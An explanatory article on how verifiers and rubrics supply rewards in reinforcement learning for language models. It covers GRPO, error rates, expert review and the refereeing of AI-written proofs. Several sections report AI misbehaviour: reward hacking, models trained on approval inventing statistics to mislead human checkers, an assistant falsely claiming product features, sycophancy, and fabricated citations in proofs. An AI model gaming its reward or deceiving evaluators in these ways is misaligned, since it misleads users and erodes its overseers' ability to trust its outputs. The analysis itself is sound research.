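# Verifiers and rubrics in AI training: telling plausible wrong answers from correct ones

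## What verifiers and rubrics do in training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models using automatic checks of their responses. The model attempts a task, a program or a second model checks the attempt, and training makes attempts like the ones that passed more likely. Developers usually apply RLVR late in training, after the model has learned language from a large body of text. They began with mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and have since extended it to medicine, law and finance, which require professional judgement to check.

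The model being trained, called the policy, generates responses to prompts. A verifier is any procedure that checks a response and returns a verdict. Developers compute a number from that verdict, called the reward, and training pushes the policy to increase it. Many verifiers compare the response with a reference answer, which the task's author considers correct.

Training updates the policy using only the reward, so if a verifier accepts an answer that merely looks right, the policy learns to write more answers like it. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors in *Checking the Checkers* and observe that the usual training algorithm amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including mistakes. Anyone who builds a verifier therefore has to know which wrong answers it accepts and whether the policy can produce them.

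### One training step

That algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, divide one step of it into sampling, scoring, normalising and updating. The policy first writes a group of responses to a single prompt, commonly 8 or 16 of them. The verifier gives each response a reward, in the simplest case 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. Normalising then turns each reward into a comparison with the rest of the group:

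Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Aᵢ is the advantage of response i. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose the policy writes eight responses, two correct and six wrong. The verifier accepts both correct responses and one wrong one, and rejects the other five. The three rewards of 1 and five of 0 have a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.484.

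| Responses | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if the verifier made no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, accepted | 1 | +1.29 | +1.73 |
| 1 wrong, accepted | 1 | +1.29 | −0.58 |
| 5 wrong, rejected | 0 | −0.77 | −0.58 |

Training reinforces the wrong response exactly as strongly as the correct ones. Without the error, each correct response would have had an advantage of +1.73, so a single bad verdict reduces the advantage of each by about a quarter. In the version of GRPO that scores only finished responses, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response also has the same advantage. If a response passed because of one confident closing sentence, training reinforces all of its text, including the bad steps along with the good ones.

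*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert's textbook, points out that dividing by the standard deviation increases the advantages when nearly all responses to a prompt fail or nearly all pass, because the standard deviation is then small. If the verifier accepts only one response in eight, that response gets an advantage of +2.65. On a prompt too hard for the policy, the one accepted response may well be the wrong answer that the verifier failed to catch, and its advantage is then twice what it was in the example above. Some variants of GRPO leave out the division for reasons like this. If all eight responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

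Each training step changes the policy very little, but a run has many steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a run of 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question, or about 5.3 million responses in total. No panel of experts could read that many, so developers have to build expert knowledge into the verifier before the run starts.

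Developers usually limit how far a single update can move the policy and penalise drift from a reference copy of the model. Both measures slow the policy's movement towards whatever earns reward, but neither indicates whether the accepted answers were right.

### The kinds of verifier

In *What is RLVR?*, Kyars lists checkable outcomes, feedback from running code and formal validation among the sources of a verifiable reward. Developers choose among five kinds of verifier.

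An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the reference answer. It suits problems whose answer is a number or a short expression, and it does not check the reasoning behind the answer.

A test suite runs a program written by the policy and checks the outputs, but only for the inputs that somebody thought to include.

A formal proof checker, such as the one in the Lean proof language, confirms that each step of a proof follows by the rules of logic. It does not check whether the formal statement being proved captures the intended problem.

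A judge is a language model that reads a response, sometimes with a reference answer, and returns a verdict or a score. It can assess prose that no program could check, but a poor response can mislead it much as it can a person.

A judge with a rubric decides whether the response meets each of several weighted criteria, usually written for that one prompt. The judge therefore answers a set of narrow questions instead of a single broad one.

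In the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while test suites and judges more often err by accepting wrong ones.

### False positives, false negatives and J

A verifier makes a false positive when it accepts a wrong response and a false negative when it rejects a correct one. Similarly, a judge grading a single rubric criterion makes a false positive when it marks an unmet criterion as met and a false negative when it marks a met criterion as unmet.

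Both terms depend on what the designer meant to reward. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a correct final answer reached through faulty steps. Accepting it is no error if the designer wanted only correct answers, but if the designer wanted sound reasoning, it is a false positive that an answer checker will produce every time. A team has to decide what it wants to reward before it can measure a verifier's errors.

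Youden's index, written J, puts the two error rates into one number:

J = (share of correct responses accepted) − (share of wrong responses accepted)

Youden's J, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for diagnostic tests, is the rate at which a verifier accepts correct responses minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. A perfect verifier has J = 1. A verifier that accepts both at the same rate, such as one that tosses a coin or accepts everything, has J = 0. If J is negative, the verifier accepts wrong responses more often than correct ones. Rad and colleagues show that when errors are random, the sign of J determines whether training improves the policy or makes it worse.

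In the worked example, the verifier accepted both correct responses and one of six wrong ones, so J is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. Even so, one in three of the responses it accepted was wrong. That share rises as prompts get harder. If the policy answers correctly only once in a hundred attempts, the same verifier accepts that one correct response along with 16 or 17 wrong ones, so about 94% of what it accepts is wrong. The share of rewarded responses that are wrong depends partly on how often the policy is right, which J doesn't measure.

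J also gives every false positive the same weight, even though the policy can exploit only some of them. Some occur more or less at random, so the policy can't learn to produce them. Others have a trigger, such as a phrase or a format that leads the judge to accept a wrong answer. A false positive that the policy can learn to produce at will is an exploitable error. A policy that learns one is reward hacking, which means it raises the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure, or while making it worse. Across their 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi found that whether the policy can exploit an error affects the outcome more than how often the error occurs.

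### How a rubric becomes a reward

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the rubric back to educational measurement, where it turned a marker's unspoken sense of quality into explicit criteria that other markers could apply. In training, the criteria also have to yield a number.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the basic formula, a weighted average of the judge's verdicts. Later work extended it to criteria with negative weight, which describe faults. The form in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) is:

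R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ max(wᵢ, 0), cut off below at 0 and above at 1

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the judge finds that the response fits the criterion's description and 0 if not. Negative weights count in the numerator but not in the denominator, so a response that fits every positive criterion and no negative ones scores exactly 1, however many criteria the rubric has.

Take the prompt "My baby has a fever" and a small rubric invented for illustration. The positive weights add up to 18.

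| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get medical care at once if the baby is under three months old | +10 | yes | no | yes |
| Asks the baby's age | +5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Explains how to take a temperature | +3 | no | yes | yes |
| Recommends aspirin | −8 | no | no | yes |
| Reward | | 15/18 = 0.83 | 8/18 = 0.44 | 10/18 = 0.56 |

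Response C recommends a drug that can seriously harm a child, yet it outranks response B because the points it earns on other criteria outweigh the penalty. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this effect compensation and treats it as a main weakness of adding up criterion scores. Cutting scores off at zero is also a problem, because a response whose only notable content was the advice to give aspirin would have its score raised from −0.44 to 0, the same as a blank page.

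Gunjal and colleagues instead phrase each fault positively, as in "does not recommend aspirin", and give it a positive weight. Under GRPO, the policy gets the same update with either wording, as long as the judge reads both the same way and the cut-off does not apply. Rewording the aspirin line adds 8 points to the numerator of every response's score and raises the denominator from 18 to 26, and the advantage formula cancels any shift or rescaling that all responses in the group share.

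The wording does matter to a person reading the scores. Under the positive wording, a blank response earns 8/26, or 0.31, for recommending nothing. If the judge overlooks the aspirin, the error is a false positive on the positively worded line and a false negative on the negatively worded one, but it raises the reward in both cases. A team that counts only false positives to estimate how much undeserved reward the judge gives will miss the second case unless it first converts the negative criteria to positive wording.

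In one common variation, implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single overall score, so nobody has to tune the weights. Another is to run the judge several times on each criterion and use the average verdict instead of a single 0 or 1, because the same judge can give different verdicts on the same response. *RAR^2* (2026), from Tencent's Hunyuan team and several universities, does this. A rubric with one criterion of weight 1, such as "the final answer matches the reference", is the ordinary verifiable reward, and Gunjal and colleagues present RLVR as this special case.

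### Where the method came from

Before verifiable rewards, developers mostly relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compared pairs of responses, a separate reward model learned to predict which one they would prefer, and its score served as the reward. This works for tone and helpfulness, but reward models also pick up accidental features of the preferred responses, such as length and formatting, and the model being trained can learn to produce those instead. *DeepSeekMath* still used GRPO with a learned reward model.

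*Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name RLVR and replaced the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward for a verified answer and nothing otherwise. It used only about 30,000 prompts, covering school and competition mathematics and instructions that a program could check were followed. The training algorithm was PPO, which is older than GRPO. For the smaller of two models, accuracy on a set of grade-school math problems rose from 84.3% to 87.6%. Adding the reward model's scores to the verified reward made results noisier.

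*DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training with answer checking, test cases and an equally weighted reward for correct format. The developers did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies hack them in large runs. They did use preference models for general conversation, where they could not check answers this way, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer use led to reward hacking there too.

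Most professional work has no answer key and no test to run. Benchmarks were already using rubrics to grade medical answers, and *Rubrics as Rewards* turned those rubrics into a training signal. By 2026 researchers were training on rubrics in medicine, finance, law, science and writing. Preference models are still in use. Lambert notes that models trained with a lot of RLVR still go through a lot of RLHF.

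### Where experts come in

Experts supply the tasks, the reference answers and the rubrics. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, uses criteria written by physicians, and PRBench has 1,100 tasks written by experts in finance and law. *RAR^2* uses both benchmarks for training and testing.

A labour market has grown up around this work. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes platforms such as Mercor that place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI companies to teach and grade models. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on these workers, follows one Mercor project from the inside. Several hundred people wrote questions a user might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of the criteria that made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the results.

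Experts can also contribute indirectly. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, based on an existing reference answer that stood in for the expert. Any mistake in that answer can pass into the rubric and then into the reward.

Experts also need to label responses as right or wrong, or criteria as met or unmet, so that a team can measure the verifier's errors before training on its verdicts. This work is easy to leave out of a budget, but it is necessary even when the verifier's verdicts are consistent. When *RAR^2* set its judge to always choose the most probable output, the judge's verdicts became more repeatable, but its agreement with the experts fell by more than 15%.

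## Why a wrong answer can look right to a non-expert

Because experts are expensive, a team building a verifier may want to use careful non-experts with a search engine instead. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues tested something close to this with GPQA, a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search would not settle them. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who held or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes found in retrospect. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, despite having unrestricted web access and spending over 30 minutes per question on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

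Each question listed the right answer beside three wrong ones. The non-experts only had to recognise it, which is closer to checking an answer than to answering from scratch. After half an hour of searching, they still scored only nine percentage points above chance.

GPQA no longer separates strong models. Its hardest part, Diamond, consists of 198 questions that both expert reviewers got right and most non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when GPQA came out, and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* now puts GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on Diamond, according to its archived results page, *GPQA Diamond*. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes GPQA as "clearly saturated". Artificial Analysis lists the expert and non-expert scores of 65% and 34% beside its Diamond results, but those scores are for the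 full set of 448 questions, so they are not a fair human baseline for the 96.3%.

The gap between experts and non-experts remains because better models do not make the questions easier for non-experts to judge. A non-expert reviewing GPT-6 Astra's 198 answers would have to find about 7 wrong ones that look much like the rest.

### The signs readers go by

A reader who doesn't know the subject has to judge an answer by signs that usually accompany correctness, such as fluent prose, the right terminology, an orderly structure, a confident tone, and citations. This is sensible with human authors, because someone who uses the vocabulary of nephrology correctly has probably studied it and is more likely to be right about kidneys.

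An expert style is evidence that an answer is correct only to the extent that it appears more often in correct answers than in wrong ones. Suppose 80% of correct answers by human authors read like an expert's work, and only 20% of wrong ones do. A reader who starts at even odds should then put the odds that an expert-sounding answer is correct at four to one. But a language model learned its style from an enormous amount of expert writing, and it applies that style to whatever it writes. If 95% of its correct answers and 95% of its wrong ones read like an expert's work, the odds should stay even. A reader who still uses the four-to-one rule will accept far too many wrong answers.

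Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed responses because the responses were assertive, flattering or long. In their own experiment, a model that had to defend a wrong answer about the funding of open-access journals invented statistical evidence and presented it as quotations with names, dates and sums of money. The person checking the answer accepted it, explaining that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

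Telling readers to watch for empty style may not help much. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sorts misleading text into four forms: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unsupported claims, and statements that are literally true but leave a false impression. In two studies with 1,200 and 300 participants, people barely agreed on which responses had these faults, with agreement between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

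### What training on approval selects for

A model that has never been rewarded for persuading anyone will still write wrong answers that look right. Training on approval can then make such answers more common. The share of a policy's answers that a checker approves is

approval = c·t + (1 − c)·f

where c is the share of answers that are correct, t is the share of correct answers the checker accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Training can raise approval by raising c, so that the policy is right more often, or by raising f, so that its wrong answers pass more often. Each extra point of c adds t − f points of approval, which is J, and each extra point of f adds 1 − c.

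Suppose a checker approves 70% of correct answers (t = 0.7) and 40% of wrong ones (f = 0.4), and a policy is correct half the time (c = 0.5). Making the policy correct 10 percentage points more often would raise its approval rate by 3 points. Making its wrong answers more persuasive, so that the checker approves 50% of them instead of 40%, would raise it by 5. Whether correctness or persuasiveness rises depends on what the policy can learn, and c hardly changes on problems beyond the policy's ability.

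Wen and colleagues used two tasks to test whether ordinary RLHF has this effect on real people. In QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for its choice. In APPS, a programming benchmark, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests, 34 on average. Thirty-five experienced readers hired online had three minutes to judge each QuALITY answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests.

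The team trained on three stand-ins for human approval: a reward model built from people's judgements of QuALITY arguments, a general reward model built from chatbot users' preferences, and, for programs, the two easiest tests for each problem. Human evaluators' approval rose in every case, while correctness hardly changed. The last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

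| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the model's training, the false positive rate rose by 24.1 points in the first QuALITY run and by 18.3 points on APPS. QuALITY offered two answers, so random guessing would accept half the wrong ones. The evaluators did slightly better than that before training and clearly worse afterwards. Lack of effort doesn't explain the increase, because they used the full three minutes in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. In a control run that rewarded true correctness, the model became more accurate and misled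 people far less often when it was wrong.

Later work, including *The Policy Cliff* (2025), cited the result as evidence of what standard RLHF does. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, then examined the code and found that the setup was far from standard. During training, the code cut the QuALITY passages to under 500 tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the passage. The policy mostly could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it, so training could reward almost nothing except persuasion. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the original training, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the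 time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the run that used the general reward model, with three changes: both models saw the full passage, a newer model replaced the original one, and the policy reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original run. Wen's team replied that they had limited the information by design, because people with little time can't read a long source either, and that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help, and that the original paper mentioned neither restriction.

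The critique also has gaps. In their summary, Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing text. But when they removed the text again and kept the other two changes, accuracy stayed near chance and the reward hacking did not return. The newer model or the new prompt must therefore explain part of the difference. They did not retrain on the programming task, where the cuts affected about a third of the prompts. They also did not repeat the human study, and nobody appears to have done so since.

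The 24.1-point rise is thus poor evidence about well-built RLHF, and better evidence of what happens when a team makes the easy mistake of having a judge grade answers about a document the judge can't see. The critique mostly doesn't apply to the "before" column. Even before any training on approval, people who could read the passage accepted more than four in ten of these wrong answers.

Liang and colleagues found related evidence in a setup without that fault. They built shopping scenarios in which an assistant had information about a product's features and the customer could see only the price. They compared a model before and after RLHF aimed at customer satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about the feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after. When its information showed that the feature was missing,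 the figure rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's probability estimates suggested that its claims had become less tied to what it believed, not that it had become more confused about the facts. The study measured what the assistant claimed but not whether customers believed it, so it does not replicate the human result.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also describes a case from a deployed product, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model extremely sycophantic, to the point of praising a user who felt like both a god and a prophet. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for users' reactions has misled people in practice, but they doubt that the same happens with paid annotators, who have instructions and no stake in hearing good news. A team that takes its reward from users' ratings should expect the problem, but there is less direct evidence about whether it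 arises with paid reviewers.

### Fewer mistakes, but harder ones to see

Better models make fewer mistakes, but Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Variation in Verification* that those mistakes are harder to catch. They had 15 language models write solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then had each model judge solutions from all 15 without a reference answer. When Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematics, it rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the gap did not arise merely because the stronger model's errors came from harder problems.

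Even if this judge accepted every correct solution, its J would be at most 0.68 on the weak model's work and 0.17 on the strong model's. The same judge would be a fairly good verifier for the weak model and nearly useless for the strong one.

Weak models contradict themselves, make basic arithmetic mistakes or never reach a final answer, and a judge can spot these faults without understanding the problem. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there. Zhou and colleagues checked this explanation by having another model look for surface errors in wrong solutions, and found fewer in those written by stronger models. Human checkers rely on similar cues. The students in Wen's study often looked first for code that would crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model wrote less of it.

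Suppose, for illustration, that the weaker model gets 60 of every 100 questions wrong and the stronger model gets 20 wrong. At the measured rejection rates, the judge would accept about 19 of the weaker model's wrong answers and about 17 of the stronger model's, so the number of accepted errors would hardly change even though the stronger model makes two-thirds fewer errors.

A more capable judge helps on some problems but not all. On problems of medium difficulty, a judge's accuracy rose steadily with its own ability to solve them. On hard mathematics, it levelled off at around 65%, where guessing gives 50%. Judges that reasoned at length before giving a verdict also became less accurate against stronger models, but the decline was smaller. Both judges and the models they judge are now much better than those in this study.

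Gupta and Joshi use the fall from 0.68 to 0.17 to argue that tests on a fixed set of answers may understate how often a verifier errs later in training. The inference is reasonable, but the figures come from two separate models, not from one policy before and after training. As they point out, nobody has yet measured the effect directly in a reinforcement learning run.

### When checking is easier than producing

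The usual argument for using less capable checkers is that checking an answer is easier than producing it. This is true for some tasks. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes patience, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Zhou and colleagues give factoring as one example and certificates in optimisation as another. Suppose a solver has to make x + y as large as possible while keeping x + 2y at most 4 and 2x + y at most 5. It returns x = 2 and y = 1, a total of 3. To prove that no better answer exists, it can add the two limits to get 3x + 3y ≤ 9, which means x + y can't exceed 3. A reader who couldn't solve the problem can still check this proof.

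In both cases the answer comes with something short that the checker can confirm by following fixed steps, and the author's style doesn't affect the result. The checker doesn't need to be able to find the answer itself. For example, Epoch AI has collected open mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, chosen so that a program can evaluate a proposed solution.

Runnable tests give part of this advantage. Running a program takes no expertise, but choosing the inputs does. In a pilot, the students in Wen's study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. In the main study, some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of them but failed at least one of the evaluator's tests. Formal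 proofs have a similar limitation, because only someone who knows the mathematics can decide whether the statement proved is the intended one.

The advantage disappears when the check needs the same knowledge as the answer. Zhou and colleagues saw this in their judges, which tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results. As problems got harder, the judges' own solutions went wrong and they began to reject correct work. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections the team analysed involved a mistake in the judge's own solution. GPQA's non-experts were in much the same position. They had to work out the science to choose among the four options, and half an hour was not enough to learn it.

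Omissions are especially hard for a non-expert to spot. A reply to the parent with the feverish baby might explain how to take a temperature and when to offer fluids but leave out the warning about babies under three months. A non-expert could look up every sentence and find it true, but would notice the missing warning only if they already knew about it.

Whether the checker lacks time or knowledge also matters. The correct answers in QuALITY came from groups of three to five ordinary readers with no time limit, so the people who failed in three minutes could probably have succeeded with longer. A team can fix that by paying for more hours. GPQA's non-experts had plenty of time and still failed. For work like that, a team needs either an expert to judge the answer or a check that an expert has broken into steps someone else can carry out.

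## What experts check when they judge an answer

Studies of how mathematicians read proofs suggest some of what experts do that careful outsiders don't. Keith Weber (2008), in *How Mathematicians Determine If an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, watched eight mathematicians decide whether arguments were valid. When they doubted a step, they sometimes worked out a rigorous proof of it, sometimes settled for an informal reason, and sometimes just tried examples. They relied heavily on what they already knew about the subject. Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of mathematicians and undergraduates. The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features. The mathematicians looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, apparently to work out the unwritten reason one line followed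 from the last.

Both studies predate proofs written by language models. First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, has since asked specialists to referee such proofs and published their reports.

### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research. The mathematicians had not released their solutions, so the systems could not look them up. One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The other three (ProofCouncil, the UCLA Moonshot Harness and Princeton's Momus) were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and have it check its work. A technical fault kept ProofCouncil from producing a solution to Problem 6, which left 39 solutions. Thirty specialists refereed them, two or three to a solution,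 without knowing which system had written each one.

The editors used the referees' reports to give each solution one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. To separate minor from major errors, referees asked themselves whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix the error without further review. A correct and comprehensible solution could not be graded below "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations.

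| Problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA Moonshot | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | minor | minor | minor | reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | minor | minor | minor | reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | minor | reject | reject | reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| 5. Stochastic equations | flawless | reject | reject | reject |
| 6. Lattice theory | none | flawless | flawless | reject |
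| 7. Combinatorial topology | flawless | minor | flawless | minor |
| 8. Matroids | reject | major | reject | reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | minor | minor | minor | reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | major | reject | major | reject |

Of the 39 solutions, 5 were flawless, 12 needed minor revisions, 3 needed major revisions and 19 were rejected. Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution in the top two grades, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions that this figure combines all four systems. ProofCouncil, the best of them, produced passing solutions to six of the nine problems it answered. Momus's developers reported signs that timeouts had corrupted its run.

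Referees mostly agreed on which solutions to reject, and disagreed about solutions near the boundary between two grades. One referee called ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 1 flawless, while another wanted minor revisions because some statements were hard to understand. A referee placed ChatGPT's solution to Problem 10 between major revisions and rejection.

ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8 caused the longest argument. It depended on a claim it presented as known, but of the two papers it cited, one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and had ideas for proving it, but they agreed that a proof would take substantial work. They debated between major revisions and rejection, and the editors rejected the solution.

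How much an author may leave out of a proof depends on the standard the reader applies. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), which uses expert-refereed proofs to test AI verifiers, describes two standards. Under its olympiad standard, a missing argument is a substantial error if it is nontrivial and the result depends on it, even when the intended strategy is obvious. Under its standard for First Proof problems, the same gap is minor if the solution states the claim and gives a coherent route to it, and nobody has found a reason the route fails. Two competent experts could therefore give the same proof opposite verdicts unless they were told which standard to use.

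Harvard FAS quotes Abouzaid as saying that a main finding of the second batch was "how hard it is to check these solutions". Newer systems have done much better. In the third batch, which First Proof (2026) reported in October, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems and ProofCouncil, now built mainly on Astra, solved nine. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, so a wrong proof scored lower than no answer. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), Anthropic's harness, Siege, declined to answer five problems and got three of the other five right. The problems and the scoring both changed between batches, so the results don't measure progress on a common scale.

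### The step where the difficulty lies

The second-batch referees repeatedly complained that solutions covered routine parts in detail but rushed the hardest step, sometimes with the remark that it followed from "standard arguments". ChatGPT's solution to Problem 8 was readable, but it spent a long time on easy material and gave the crucial step one vague paragraph, citing important books and papers unrelated to the claim. On Problem 5, the UCLA harness listed several conditions that would each imply the desired result but did not show that any of them held. Momus solved an easy case of Problem 6, then used an unjustified claim to declare the whole problem solved.

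An outsider could easily mistake a detailed proof for a careful one. A specialist knows which part of the problem is hard and can check it first. If the proof covers that part in three lines, either the author has found something remarkable or the proof has a gap.

Experts can write down some of this knowledge in advance. Before testing, First Proof's contributors had to describe the strategy of their proof, what was new in it and how hard the problem was. For Problem 8, Sam Payne and Jidong Wang listed three steps: seeing that the answer is yes, constructing a map, and verifying that the map does what it should. They gave an advanced AI system a 60–70% chance of managing the first two and a 40–50% chance of a clear and correct verification. With that note, even a reviewer from a neighbouring field would know to check the verification first.

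### Whether the source contains the claim

In its solution to Problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it was supposed to prove, then derived the answer in a few lines. It cited the theorem as Proposition 9.1 of a paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. The paper exists, but it contains no such statement. On Problem 3, the proofs from both the UCLA harness and ChatGPT relied on two lemmas that the referees could not find in the cited sources. In its solution to Problem 10, Momus invented a definition of the central concept and cited a paper written before that concept existed in the generality the problem required.

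Experts therefore have to check more than whether a cited source exists and discusses the right subject. ChatGPT's solution to Problem 5 cites a real result but overstates what it proves. The result guarantees a property "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions as long as they have probability zero, but the solution assumes the property holds everywhere. The whole difficulty of the problem lies in those exceptions. Abouzaid and colleagues write that the error would be hard for a non-expert to isolate. All three referees recommended rejection.

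A wrong citation can also be harmless. On Problem 2, ChatGPT cited a 1930 paper for a smooth construction, but the construction in that paper is less smooth than the argument needs. A 1977 paper contains the right one, so correcting the reference repairs the proof, and the referees did not lower the grade. An expert checks how much of the argument would still hold without the citation.

Checking citations is still worthwhile with newer models. In the third batch, First Proof's reviewers judged the citations adequate in only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions and in 7 of ProofCouncil's.

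Experts do not always check citations. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, asked ten scientists and engineers to judge a system's answers to questions about papers they had written. All ten compared the answers with their papers, but only one set out to check the full citations. Another noticed a false citation because it got the participant's own name wrong. When the researchers then gave them a checklist of possible errors, at least five found fabricated details in citations. They already knew enough to spot these errors and needed only a reminder to look.

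### The condition that changes the answer

Suppose a patient takes phenytoin, a drug that prevents seizures. A blood test shows a total phenytoin level of 8 mg/L, below the usual range of 10 to 20. The patient's albumin, a blood protein, is 2.0 g/dL. Someone asks a model what to do, and it answers that the level is too low and the dose should go up.

A non-expert who checks this answer will find that 8 is below 10 and that doctors do raise a drug's dose when its level is too low. To them, the albumin looks like just another lab result, but a clinician knows that it changes how to read the phenytoin level. Normally, about 90% of the phenytoin in the blood is bound to albumin, and only the free part acts on the brain. The test measures the bound and free drug together. This patient has roughly half the normal amount of albumin, so a larger share of the drug is free, and the total makes the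 patient look undertreated.

The Sheiner–Tozer formula estimates what the total would be if the albumin were normal:

adjusted level = total level / (0.2 × albumin + 0.1)

For this patient, the formula gives 8 / (0.2 × 2.0 + 0.1) = 8 / 0.5 = 16 mg/L, well within the range. Raising the dose would risk toxicity, especially because the body's capacity to clear phenytoin is limited, so a small increase in dose can raise the level a lot.

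The formula is imprecise. In *Revised Winter-Tozer Equation for Normalized Phenytoin Concentrations in Trauma and Elderly Patients with Hypoalbuminemia* (1997), Gail Anderson and colleagues replaced the 0.2 with 0.25 for those patients, which would make the result 13.3. For patients with severe kidney failure, clinicians have traditionally used 0.1, which would make it 26.7, well above the range. So the same blood test could indicate too little drug, enough or too much, depending on facts missing from the question. An expert would ask about the patient's kidneys and other medicines, and would have the laboratory measure the free level directly. (This example is not dosing advice.) A rubric for this question needs a criterion about albumin, because without one the plausible answer will pass.

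A mathematical proof can also go wrong by using a true theorem where its conditions don't hold. On Problem 2, Momus applied a published theorem about paper Möbius bands, but the theorem assumes that the paper doesn't stretch, and the maps in the problem stretch it.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, describe a model's answer to one of the ten questions that Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released without formal grading as the first batch of *First Proof*. The question, by Martin Hairer, was whether shifting a certain random field leaves it statistically comparable to the original. The model's answer was yes, based on the premise that the field is comparable to a simpler, well-understood one, which was presented as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". The rest of the argument follows correctly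 from that premise, but the premise is false in three dimensions, the case Hairer asked about.

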